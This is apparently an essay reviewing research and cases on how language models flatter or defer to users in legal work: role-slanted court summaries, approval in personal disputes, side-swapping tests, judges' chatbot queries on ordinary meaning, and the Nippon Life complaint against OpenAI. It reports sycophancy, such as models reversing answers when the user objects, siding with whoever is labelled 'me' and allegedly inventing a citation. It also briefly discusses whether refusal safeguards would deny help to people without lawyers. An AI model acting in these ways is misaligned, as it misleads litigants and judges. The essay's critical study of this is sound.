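A summary is a harder case than a brief, because readers expect it to be complete. Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. Each model wrote four summaries of each decision, each for a different reader. For criminal decisions, the readers were a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and someone with no stated role. For private law decisions, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

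Other models then listed the facts and the steps of legal reasoning in each full decision. They labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for the defence or the plaintiff, and checked whether each summary included it. The bias score is the share of favourable items that the summary includes minus the share of unfavourable items that it includes. A summary that includes 60% of the favourable facts and 55% of the unfavourable ones scores 0.05.

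Summaries for lawyers generally included fewer facts than those for a judge or for no stated role. They favoured the lawyer's client only slightly. In criminal cases, the fact scores of the defence and prosecution summaries differed by 1.1 or 2.2 percentage points, depending on which model did the labelling. For reasoning, the difference was about 7 points with either model. Summaries with no stated role favoured the defence on facts slightly more than summaries for the defence lawyer did. In private law, the two labelling models gave different results on whether summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer favoured the plaintiff.

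Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference when they read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The bias score measures only which facts and reasons a summary includes, not its tone, their order or the space it gives to rebuttal. That may explain the gap, though five criminal cases are too few to be sure.

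Some prompts asked for balance. The judge's required impartiality, and the prosecutor's required attention to facts on both sides. Lawyers' prompts asked the model to anticipate and refute the other side's arguments, which improves a brief but is hardly a request for balance. Cho and colleagues report that summaries favoured the assigned role even with such instructions, but they never ran the same role without them, so the study can't show how much the instructions helped. In a preliminary test, o3-mini scored omissions from 0 to 10, using a law blog's summary as the standard. The judge's summaries averaged about 6.5, the prosecutor's were 0.15 higher and the other lawyers' about half a point higher. The prosecutor's instruction may have worked, or the models may write similar summaries for prosecutors and judges even without it.

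A defence summary serves the defence lawyer who asked for it, but it can mislead someone else who finds it in the firm's files without the prompt and takes it for a neutral account. Cho and colleagues recommend checking summaries for omissions before using them in later work. They also warn that a model may infer the user's role from earlier conversations and slant a summary without being asked. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a short user profile increased inappropriate agreement in the Meta study.

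### Approval in personal disputes

Many people who reveal their side are not lawyers and want to know whether they did anything wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what such users had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The human rate was 39%, so "47% more" could mean a rate of about 57%, or 86% if it refers to percentage points. The rate also excludes most replies, because they neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved.

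A second set of questions is easier to interpret. It consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which also used posts from this forum, gives an average of 42%, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. The readers had seen the same one-sided story as the models, so missing facts can't explain the difference.

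A tenant who describes a dispute and asks "Was I in the wrong?" is much like these users, so some of this tendency probably carries over. But approving of someone's conduct is different from predicting a judgment, since a tenant can behave badly and still be entitled to the deposit. The model can also check a written rule in a legal dispute, unlike in a quarrel between friends. The forum's votes, which Cheng and colleagues say probably reflect American norms, are a poor guide to what a court would decide.

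Approval also affected the people who received it. In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. On a seven-point scale, those whose model affirmed them rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others, and they were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. A similar effect on litigants would make settlement harder, but the experiment did not involve legal disputes.

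These results don't show whether a model favours the user or is lenient to everyone. *ELEPHANT* addresses this by giving a model the same conflict from each person's point of view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls clearing both people the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is a little too strong, since both people in a quarrel may have behaved tolerably. A legal dispute would make a cleaner test, because the landlord can't be both entitled to keep the $1,200 and obliged to return it.

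### Changing only the side

The closest thing to that test comes from Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and child custody, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only their order and which one was labeled "my side" changed. The model had to say in one word whether it sided with the user or the other party.

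Christian and Mazor measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the odds that it would choose a given party. Relabelling that party from "them" to "me" raised this figure by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. If the two accounts were otherwise equally convincing, a shift of 9.34 would mean GPT-4.1 sided with the user about 99% of the time, whichever party the user was. The effect varied a lot across the 60 disputes. Qwen favoured the user in all of them, but GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority.

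Both models are old, and the question "would you side with me or with them?" practically invites the model to side with the asker. The one-word format also ruled out "it depends". No published test seems to do the same with legal verdicts while changing only the stated side. Until someone runs one, we can only infer from related evidence how far a stated side moves a legal conclusion.

A simple test would give the model the tenant's and the landlord's accounts of the deposit dispute, along with the statute, and ask whether the landlord may keep all, part or none of the money. The asker would be the tenant in half the prompts and the landlord in the other half. A neutral control version would label the parties Person D and Person Q.

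A tester would have to run each version with the accounts in both orders. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 17.2% of trials for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning and in 57.8% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Neither model chose the first party significantly more often than the second, so a tester who looked only at averages would have missed these changes. Some of them may be ordinary variation, but a tester who always put the asker's account first could mistake an effect of order for deference.

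Christian and Mazor also tried to remove the preference for the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party, with an average shift of 5.94 in the opposite direction. Telling it to ignore which party was the user reduced the bias without removing it. Hiding the user's identity worked better. A fresh copy of the model decided between parties named with random letters, and the original model saw that decision before giving its own answer. GPT-4.1 still followed the blind decision more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, a strong term for a 7-point difference. A user can avoid the problem by relying on the blind answer directly.

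The reworded deposit question from earlier gets the tenant such an answer, since it doesn't reveal who is asking. But if the message spends three paragraphs on the tenant's photographs and one line on the landlord's reasons, the model can guess who wrote it. The tenant has to set out the landlord's account as fully as the landlord would.

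## Asking what a statute or contract means

A judge who asks a chatbot what a word means has no client and usually states no opinion, so the model has no obvious side to favour. But the judge can ask for a definition or ask whether the word covers the disputed facts, and the second question names a possible answer. Judges on two US appeal courts have published the questions they asked.

### The questions judges asked

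In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether James Snell's insurance for "landscaping" covered a claim over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case without defining the word, because Snell had said in his insurance application that his work did not include recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

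Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion, about his attempts to settle the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints it in full. Newsom had read several dictionary definitions but found no single test in them. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, though he couldn't say why. He and a clerk then tried ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

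Newsom returned to the idea a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, according to *Generative Misinterpretation* by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein.

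In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a woman's conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car. The majority found too little evidence that the dog would suffer and relied on an older case, *Jordan*, about a dog left out in the cold. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought it was common knowledge that a hot car endangers a dog but less clear that cold does, and he asked ChatGPT about both situations.

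| Case | Question | Answer it names | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Snell* | "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" | None | Both chatbots defined it broadly, as changing the visible features of land |
| *Snell* | "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" | It is landscaping | ChatGPT: yes, it can be. Bard: it depends on the definition |
| *Deleon* | "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" | None | Wording varied, but the definitions consistently required tangible force |
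| *Ross* | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F, with the windows slightly open? | It is harmful | Yes |
| *Ross*, on the facts of *Jordan* | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It is harmful | It depends |

Grimmelmann and colleagues write that both chatbots answered yes to the trampoline question, but the transcript in Newsom's appendix shows that Bard called it a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded only that the work "just might be" landscaping.

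ChatGPT's definition matched Newsom's impression of the word. This can't have been deference, because his question didn't reveal his view. He worried about accepting the definition just because he agreed with it, so he then asked about the trampoline. He later thought this second question might have been a mistake. In his view, models work best when they describe how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and the judge should apply the meaning to the facts.

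The trampoline question allows either answer, so it isn't leading in the courtroom sense. But it names only one answer, and nobody asked the reverse ("Is installing an in-ground trampoline something other than landscaping?"). It also mentions only one part of the job, though Snell had dug a pit, built a retaining wall and added a decorative wooden border. A question about the wall and border would describe the same project and might well get more yeses, although no one seems to have tested this.

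The open question avoids both problems but leaves the dispute unresolved. A definition that covers any visible change to land for practical purposes seems to include a trampoline, but a judge could reasonably read a list of plants, paths and fences as excluding one. In *Deleon*, definitions that required tangible force suggested that pointing a gun was not physical restraint. The court applied the longer sentence anyway, with Newsom concurring.

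Deahl's two questions had the same form but got different replies, so a habit of saying yes can't explain his result. However, the questions differed in the dog's breed, the length of time and the weather, and nobody asked whether either situation was safe. The court also had to decide whether the evidence proved harm beyond a reasonable doubt, and ChatGPT can say that hot cars are dangerous without answering that. Deahl stressed that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge and counted its replies only as a point in favour. His questions were about how the world works, so *Ross* provides little evidence about using models to define words.

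### The case for asking

Newsom's main argument is that ordinary meaning is how people talk, and that developers train models on an enormous amount of what people have written, from novels to comment threads. Models can also use context, for example to tell a baseball bat from the animal. They cost little or nothing to use, whereas judges have neither the time nor the money to survey the public about every disputed word.

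He also argues that models can make interpretation more transparent. Judges choose among dictionaries and rarely explain the choice, but a judge who uses a chatbot can publish every question and reply, as he did. He recommends trying several wordings and several models, and using the replies alongside dictionaries and other evidence. He says repeatedly that a model should not decide the case.

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which influenced Newsom, law professors Arbel and Hoffman argued for using language models to interpret contracts. Newsom asked about a word on its own, but Arbel and Hoffman often gave a model the whole contract and asked a narrow question about it. In one example, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions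 of dollars depended on which filing counted. They asked whether "the first filing or the second one" set the date, then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to its next word. "Second" had a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

Grimmelmann and colleagues describe Arbel and Hoffman's claim as modest in some places and bold in others. Arbel and Hoffman reject "robot judges" and warn against taking the probabilities literally, but they also say the method is "good enough" for many cases in which courts now use slower and more expensive methods. For a litigant who can't afford experts, the alternative is often a judge's intuition and a dictionary rather than a survey or a careful study of usage.

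The divorce question names both possible answers, so it is better balanced than the trampoline question. In another of their tests, they asked several models 20 versions of a yes-or-no question about a contract. "Yes" always meant agreeing with the judge's reading, so a model that favours "yes" would support the judge in all 20.

Engel and McAdams took the most care over prompt wording. They studied the rule "no vehicles in the park", a standard puzzle in legal theory, by asking GPT whether buses, bicycles, roller skates and other objects are vehicles. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the replies with people's answers in a survey by Kevin Tobia. Several prompts failed before they found the best one, which asked about belief and had GPT reply on a graded scale. Choosing a prompt because its replies match people's answers is much better than choosing one because it gives the result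 a judge or party wants.

Lee and Egbert are not persuaded. In *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, they point out that the chosen prompt matched the survey well for trucks, cars, buses and mopeds but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars. The prompt therefore worked worst on the objects a court would most need help with, since almost everyone knows that a truck is a vehicle. They also see no reason to think that a prompt tuned on "vehicle" would work for "landscaping".

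Kruse (2026) uses the same survey differently. He had GPT-4o play each of Tobia's 2,835 participants, with realistic demographic details, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human answers about "vehicle" (p = 0.915). This does not show that no difference exists. GPT-4o may also have seen Tobia's results in training, a problem that Kruse says he addresses. He proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt, which would prevent a judge or lawyer from rewording the question until the answer suits them. Whoever writes the prompt would still choose the wording for everyone.

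### Changes that don't depend on the asker's view

Most of the published evidence against using models to interpret statutes and contracts is about their sensitivity to format, such as the order of the options or how the question is worded, rather than deference to the asker's view.

#### Rerunning the proponents' examples

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated several of the proponents' experiments with small changes. OpenAI had retired the model that Arbel and Hoffman used for the divorce question, so they tried a later one, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1, whereas the original model had favoured the second by more than 100 to 1.

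The later model's preference also depended on how its own sentence began. When it was completing "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but when it was completing "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple-choice, the GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models mostly picked option A, whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers depended less on the order of the options but were affected by the spouses' first names. These two models avoided committing to an answer about 80% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and about 50% of the time when Jennie was paying Mark.

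They also put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer, that a trampoline is not typically landscaping. They examined the probabilities and found that the second answer depended on incidental words in the first. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it. So a judge who asks for a definition and then asks about the facts in the same chat may get an answer that depends on a chance phrase in the definition. Asking the two questions in separate chats would avoid this.

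Nielsen and colleagues also reran the *Snell* prompts on a successor model. If an answer changes in a rerun like this, the cause could be the new model or ordinary variation between runs. Telling these apart requires many runs on both models, which is impossible once the vendor has retired the old one.

One surprising example involved no change to the question. Arbel and Hoffman had used models to examine an insurance clause about floods that was disputed in litigation over Hurricane Katrina. Models represent text as a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Arbel and Hoffman used this to measure how close the clause was to words for natural and man-made causes of flooding. The two kinds of cause were mixed together in their closeness to the clause, and Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the view that a flood can be man-made.

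Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the models and the words but changed the reference point for measuring similarity, the scaling of the results, or both. They reproduced the original result with Arbel and Hoffman's choices. Changing only the scaling made the evidence inconclusive, and changing only the reference point made the test fail its check with unrelated terms. Changing both separated natural causes from man-made ones, which reversed the conclusion. All of these choices were reasonable, and few judges would know that anyone had made them.

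Newsom suggested asking models how confident they are, but Grimmelmann and colleagues show why the figures they give are hard to interpret. In another of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, ChatGPT wrote that policyholders were 90% likely to expect cover for a burglary. That "90%" is text the model produced, while the 94.72% in the divorce example is the probability of a particular next word. When asked to fill in a rating out of 100 with no information about what it was rating, GPT-3.5 chose one of 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60 about 45% of the time.

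Proponents can reply that these experiments mostly used old models, and that Arbel and Hoffman presented their work as an introduction to a technique that still needs testing, expect better models to agree more often, and advise judges to compare several. Agreement between models does not prove much by itself, though, since the GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models agreed on option A. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that repeated runs can measure random variation, but their main objection is that repeating one wording many times tells a judge nothing about the effects of a different wording, model or setting. In *Deleon*, Newsom put the same question to several models.

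#### Testing many wordings

Choi (2025) tested the effect of wording on a much larger scale. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman, then measured the relative probability that models gave to the two possible answers. The probabilities varied considerably with the paraphrase, across different models and ways of processing their output.

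There are two good objections to Choi's study. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, as Purushothama and colleagues note, so a changed answer may sometimes have been a sensible response to a different question. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models to fill gaps in contracts, also points out that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the final verdict flips, which is what matters to the parties. For example, if the probability of "covered" ranges from 60% to 95% across the paraphrases, the more likely answer never changes, but it does change if the range is only 48% to 52%.

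Purushothama and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the content as constant as possible across nine question formats and counting verdicts. The plain "is John covered, yes or no?" accounted for only 3% of the answers that went against a model's usual verdict, and "do you disagree" for 21%. Even after the researchers dropped the four most disruptive formats, a model's answers were unanimous in only 33% of cases, so a defender of the method can't blame all the inconsistency on confusing questions that no judge would ask.

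GPT-4 did better than that average suggests. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 insurance scenarios, though in all nine for just 5. In a close case, a litigant might still lose because the question was asked in one of the remaining formats, but these failures are much less severe than those of the smallest models.

### Changes toward a suggested reading

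In their other post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Lee and Egbert describe the most direct test of deference on a question of meaning. They asked ChatGPT the trampoline question and got a yes, as Newsom had. When they said they thought the answer was incorrect and asked again, ChatGPT answered that installing a trampoline typically is not landscaping.

They argue that this disqualifies chatbots as evidence. Newsom is a textualist, meaning he looks to a text's ordinary meaning rather than to what a judge thinks its policy should be. External evidence of meaning is supposed to limit the influence of a judge's own preferences, and evidence that changes when the judge objects can't do that. They prefer to count how people have used "landscaping" in a large collection of texts, because that count would not change if a judge disliked it.

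The argument is sound if the effect is real, but one conversation with no control can't show that it is, because ChatGPT also said no in 18 of Lee and Egbert's 100 fresh queries. The trial is more relevant to a judge or lawyer who keeps questioning an answer they dislike than to Newsom, who did not argue with the chatbot.

Newsom was at first troubled that the models' answers in *Deleon* varied, but he came to see the variation as useful. He reasoned that ordinary speakers would also phrase their definitions differently, so repeated answers resemble a survey. Lee and Egbert object that 30 answers from three models aren't 30 people's opinions. Asking one person the same question ten times shows how consistent that person is, but it shows little about how the public uses a word.

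Some of Purushothama and colleagues' formats also suggest a conclusion by asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Under the plain question, the instruction-tuned version of the larger Llama model chose "not covered" in 79 of 138 scenarios. When asked whether it agreed that John was *not* covered, it chose "not covered" overwhelmingly. The 46-point gap between the two "agree" wordings implies that, when asked whether it agreed that John *was* covered, it chose "covered" in roughly half the scenarios, not far above the 43% for the plain question. The suggestion therefore had a large effect in only one direction, whereas a model that accepted any suggestion would have moved both ways. The format also doesn't state the asker's opinion, so it tests the effect of a suggested answer rather than of a known preference.

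Waldon and colleagues took Newsom's questions from his two cases and, as Purushothama and colleagues report, made subtle changes to them to get the opposite judgment. This shows that the prompt shopping Waldon and colleagues warn about can work, but not how often an ordinary question would get a wrong answer, because the researchers selected the changes for their effect. They tested only two examples, but the result is still relevant to courts, where each side has a reason to look for wording that produces the answer it wants.

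Removing the asker's opinion from the question helps against deference but not against sensitivity to format, because every question has some format. The judge needs to see how the answer varies across several reasonable formats, and an answer that changes among them is weak evidence for either reading.

### Whether the answers match ordinary speakers

A model could consistently give answers that nobody else would give, so stability alone is not evidence of ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues used as their standard a survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US, who said whether a policyholder was covered. About 30 people judged each scenario.

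The researchers measured the match with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers explain. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with the plain question, and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B reached 0.52. No smaller model exceeded 0.5 in any format. With the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" that their method could find, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, while always guessing "covered" would be right in 61%. The researchers needed the human answers to set that cut-off, so a judge with a new case could not count on 83% accuracy.

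One of GPT-4's misses shows how a question can direct attention to the wrong word. Belinda's insurance policy covers damage from an "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills her bath with paint for dipping sculptures, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The researchers had asked GPT-4 how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath is plainly inside the house. People may have said no because paint isn't water. Purushothama and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, GPT-4 gave a reasonable answer about the phrase it was told to consider and a poor one about the policy. A judge who asks a model only about the word the lawyers have argued over could misdirect it in the same way.

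Eric Martínez (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from similar figures. In a study that Purushothama and colleagues summarise, he used questions from real US cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. He argues that, under controlled conditions, models track the public at least as well as the court does. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. If judges also misjudge how the public reads a text, a model might still improve on their intuition, but only if its mistakes differ from theirs and they don't treat it as an authority.

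Critics also doubt that training on a lot of text gives models the relevant knowledge. Waldon and colleagues challenge the assumptions that the training text reflects natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to describe ordinary language correctly, and that a model can accurately summarise its own training data. Lee and Egbert add that a large collection of text isn't necessarily representative, and that OpenAI doesn't reveal enough about its sources for anyone to check. Purushothama and colleagues think a model asked for a word's meaning probably draws on what people have written *about* the word, such as dictionary entries, rather than on how they use it. This might explain why Newsom's definitions fitted the dictionaries so well, in which case they were not independent evidence.

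A proponent can answer that it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers if they match what people say. Arbel argues along these lines in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), comparing models' answers with people's answers in earlier experiments on negligence, consent and contracts. The models often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect, but they reproduced the direction of people's judgments, even where those judgments conflict with legal doctrine. Matching laypeople in those cases is an advantage when the question is a text's ordinary meaning.

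#### Newer models

Tests of newer models suggest that sensitivity to format is the easier problem to fix. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human judgments on similar insurance questions and tested GPT-5. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 was relatively robust to wording changes when it reasoned before answering, but still did not match people's judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this work, says that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

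More stable answers weaken the objections of Choi and of Grimmelmann and colleagues, but they could make remaining errors harder to notice. A judge who tries five wordings on an unstable model will probably see the answers conflict, but a stable model that misreads the paint policy may do so all five times, and the judge may take the repetition for confirmation. Petersen and colleagues' formats also don't show whether GPT-5 would defer to a judge who stated a preferred reading.

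*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a related legal standard. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations more. One statistical test found significant differences between models and people on 19 of the 25 questions, including four extreme ones. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. These questions were not about the meaning of words, but a similar lean in interpretation would matter in a dispute with a government agency or an insurer. Rewording the question to hide the asker's view would not remove this lean, because it comes from the model.

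## Litigants and judges who want a particular answer

A tester can hide which answer the asker wants, but people who use a model in a real case usually want to win it or, if they are judges, may already have decided it.

### A litigant who took agreement for advice

In March 2026 the US insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago. The insurer blames ChatGPT for many filings by Graciela Dela Torre, who had once sued it and settled. Most of the public account comes from this complaint. Nippon alleges everything beyond its own actions "upon information and belief", meaning it believes these allegations but doesn't claim to know them first-hand.

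The settlement is well documented. Dela Torre received long-term disability benefits under her employer's policy until Nippon stopped them in November 2021, and she sued a year later. In January 2024 she released Nippon from all claims over the policy, Nippon paid her, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars her from suing again on the same claim.

According to the complaint, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that errors and omissions had affected the settlement and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied four days later, denying the errors and explaining that she could not reopen a case she had released. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his letter dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

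Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court set aside a final judgment on a few listed grounds. The motion argued, among other things, that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but for this it relied on a part of the rule about misconduct by an opposing party. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, finding the settlement valid and writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

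The day before that ruling, Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon lists 30 documents that she filed in the first case after the motion to reopen and 57 in the second (excluding one duplicate entry). It says ChatGPT drafted or helped with all of them.

One of them cites a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but no case of that name appears at the citation given. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was asked whether it was familiar with the case, said that it was, and gave the same citation. Nippon treats this as a sign that ChatGPT invented the case. But the question suggested that the case exists, so the "yes" is weak evidence that ChatGPT invented it. The matching citation is better evidence, provided the question didn't include it.

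#### Whether ChatGPT deferred to her

Dela Torre's question suggested an answer, gaslighting, and showed that she was at odds with the lawyer who wrote the letter. She also asked about her lawyer's motives instead of the law. Whether she could reopen the case was a separate question, and the judge's ruling soon confirmed her lawyer's answer. A reply that criticised the letter's tone could still have left her thinking the legal advice was wrong.

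She had some reason to want a second opinion, since she had accused the lawyer of mistakes and he was judging his own work. A more useful question would have been "My lawyer says I can't reopen a case that I settled and released a year ago. Is that right, and are there exceptions?"

The complaint doesn't prove that ChatGPT deferred to Dela Torre. It only summarises the reply about gaslighting, and it includes no neutral comparison, such as ChatGPT's reply when given the same letter and asked whether the legal advice was sound. Dela Torre also wanted to challenge the settlement before she uploaded the letter, so ChatGPT can't have given her the idea. At most, its agreement removed the person who was telling her not to do it.

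Stanford Law School takes Nippon's account largely as fact and divides such conversations into four stages:

1. The model explains the law in a way that fits the user's facts.
2. It applies the law to the user's case.
3. It changes its assessment to suit the conclusion the user wants.
4. It recommends an action or drafts a legal document.

Only the third stage is sycophancy. In Stanford's view, legal advice begins at the second stage, so a model can give unlicensed advice without being sycophantic. Sycophancy makes the user more likely to file something.

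A motion is advocacy, so a draft that argued only her side was what Dela Torre had asked for. If Nippon's account is right, the damage came from the lack of advice, because nothing in the chat made her consider how likely the motion was to fail.

Stanford proposes adding obstacles at the later stages. Before drafting anything for filing, the model would ask for missing facts, separate what the user claims from what the record shows, and present the counterarguments. It would stop and refer the user to a lawyer if the conversation revealed that the user had a deadline, a risk of criminal charges, an adverse final judgment or a lawyer already. This would probably have stopped Dela Torre's motion. But almost every lawsuit has deadlines, so the rule could also deny help to most people who represent themselves because they can't afford a lawyer.

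#### OpenAI's response

In its complaint, Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to breach the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. OpenAI added that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon notes in the complaint that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 2025, months after the filings began.

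Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing ChatGPT as a tool that "relies on statistics to predict the most appropriate sequence of words". OpenAI concludes that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by saying that ChatGPT has no intentions while praising it for widening access to justice. The two positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, because a system with no intentions can still write a useful brief. It can also side with its user without intending to. Whether ChatGPT has intentions may therefore affect who is liable, but it doesn't determine whether ChatGPT deferred to Dela Torre.

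In its answering brief, Nippon tries to avoid the problem by attributing the intent to OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI trained the model, is responsible for the tool and knew of the chats through its monitoring. Nippon later cited OpenAI's own account of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks this supports Nippon's view of the models, but it is weak evidence about the chats with Dela Torre because the agents were newer systems taking a hacking test.

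The case was still pending when Kalish's article appeared on 9 October 2026. Even a ruling on OpenAI's motion wouldn't establish what ChatGPT did, because US courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the law would provide a remedy.

Kalish also cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't show how many of these people acted on bad advice. But it suggests that many litigants now use a model, usually without a lawyer to contradict it.

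### A judge who decides first and then asks for reasons

Dela Torre asked a model about a conclusion she disliked. A judge can instead ask for reasons to support a conclusion they have already reached. *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) is an ethnographic study of a court in Shenzhen, China. Nielsen and colleagues report that the judges decided the outcome and then prompted a model to justify it. Liu and Li found that the generated arguments always supported the judges' initial decisions.

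Liu and Li worry that judges who review such arguments can easily overlook errors that agree with their decisions, even though they remain accountable for the reasons. Suppose a judge has decided the deposit case for the tenant and asks a model to explain why the deduction was unlawful. The reply cites a rule that landlords must repaint every two years at their own expense. This judge has less reason to look up the rule than one leaning toward the landlord, who would find it an obstacle, so an invented rule could end up in the judgment.

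If a model agrees with every decision a judge makes, its agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. Suppose a judge decides correctly 80% of the time. If the model drafts convincing reasons for every decision, a convincing draft leaves the chance that the judge is right at 80%. If it could draft convincing reasons for 95% of the correct decisions but only 40% of the wrong ones, a convincing draft would raise that chance to about 90%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to 25%.

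Liu and Li's finding doesn't show how often the judges were wrong, and the arguments might all have supported the decisions because the decisions were sound. It also doesn't show sycophancy in the strict sense, because a judge who asks for a justification is asking for advocacy, which the model supplied. The finding would be more worrying if the model had defended the opposite outcomes just as readily, as it probably would have in close cases.

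Judges often delegate drafting to law clerks, but delegating it to a model is different because a clerk who can't make the reasons work can go back to the judge and explain why. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a judge who doesn't draft the opinion is really deciding, since judges have traditionally done much of their analysis while writing reasons that others will examine and contest. A judge who reads "the scuffs were ordinary wear" in a fluent draft may miss that nobody proved how old the paint was, which the judge might have noticed when writing the sentence.

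Nielsen and colleagues also hypothesize that judges will turn to models most often in hard cases, where judges are least certain and a model may be most likely to fail. If they are right, the risk is greatest where either outcome would be easy to defend. Outsiders might not notice, since judges rarely document their chats and about 86% of US federal appeals decisions were unpublished in 2024.

### A party whose words reach the model that decides

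Litigants can also influence a model they never talk to. If a judge gives a model both parties' filings and asks who should win, a tendency to side with the user doesn't favour either party, because the user is the judge. The filings can still persuade the model, and whether that is a fault depends on what persuaded it.

#### How persuadable a judge should be

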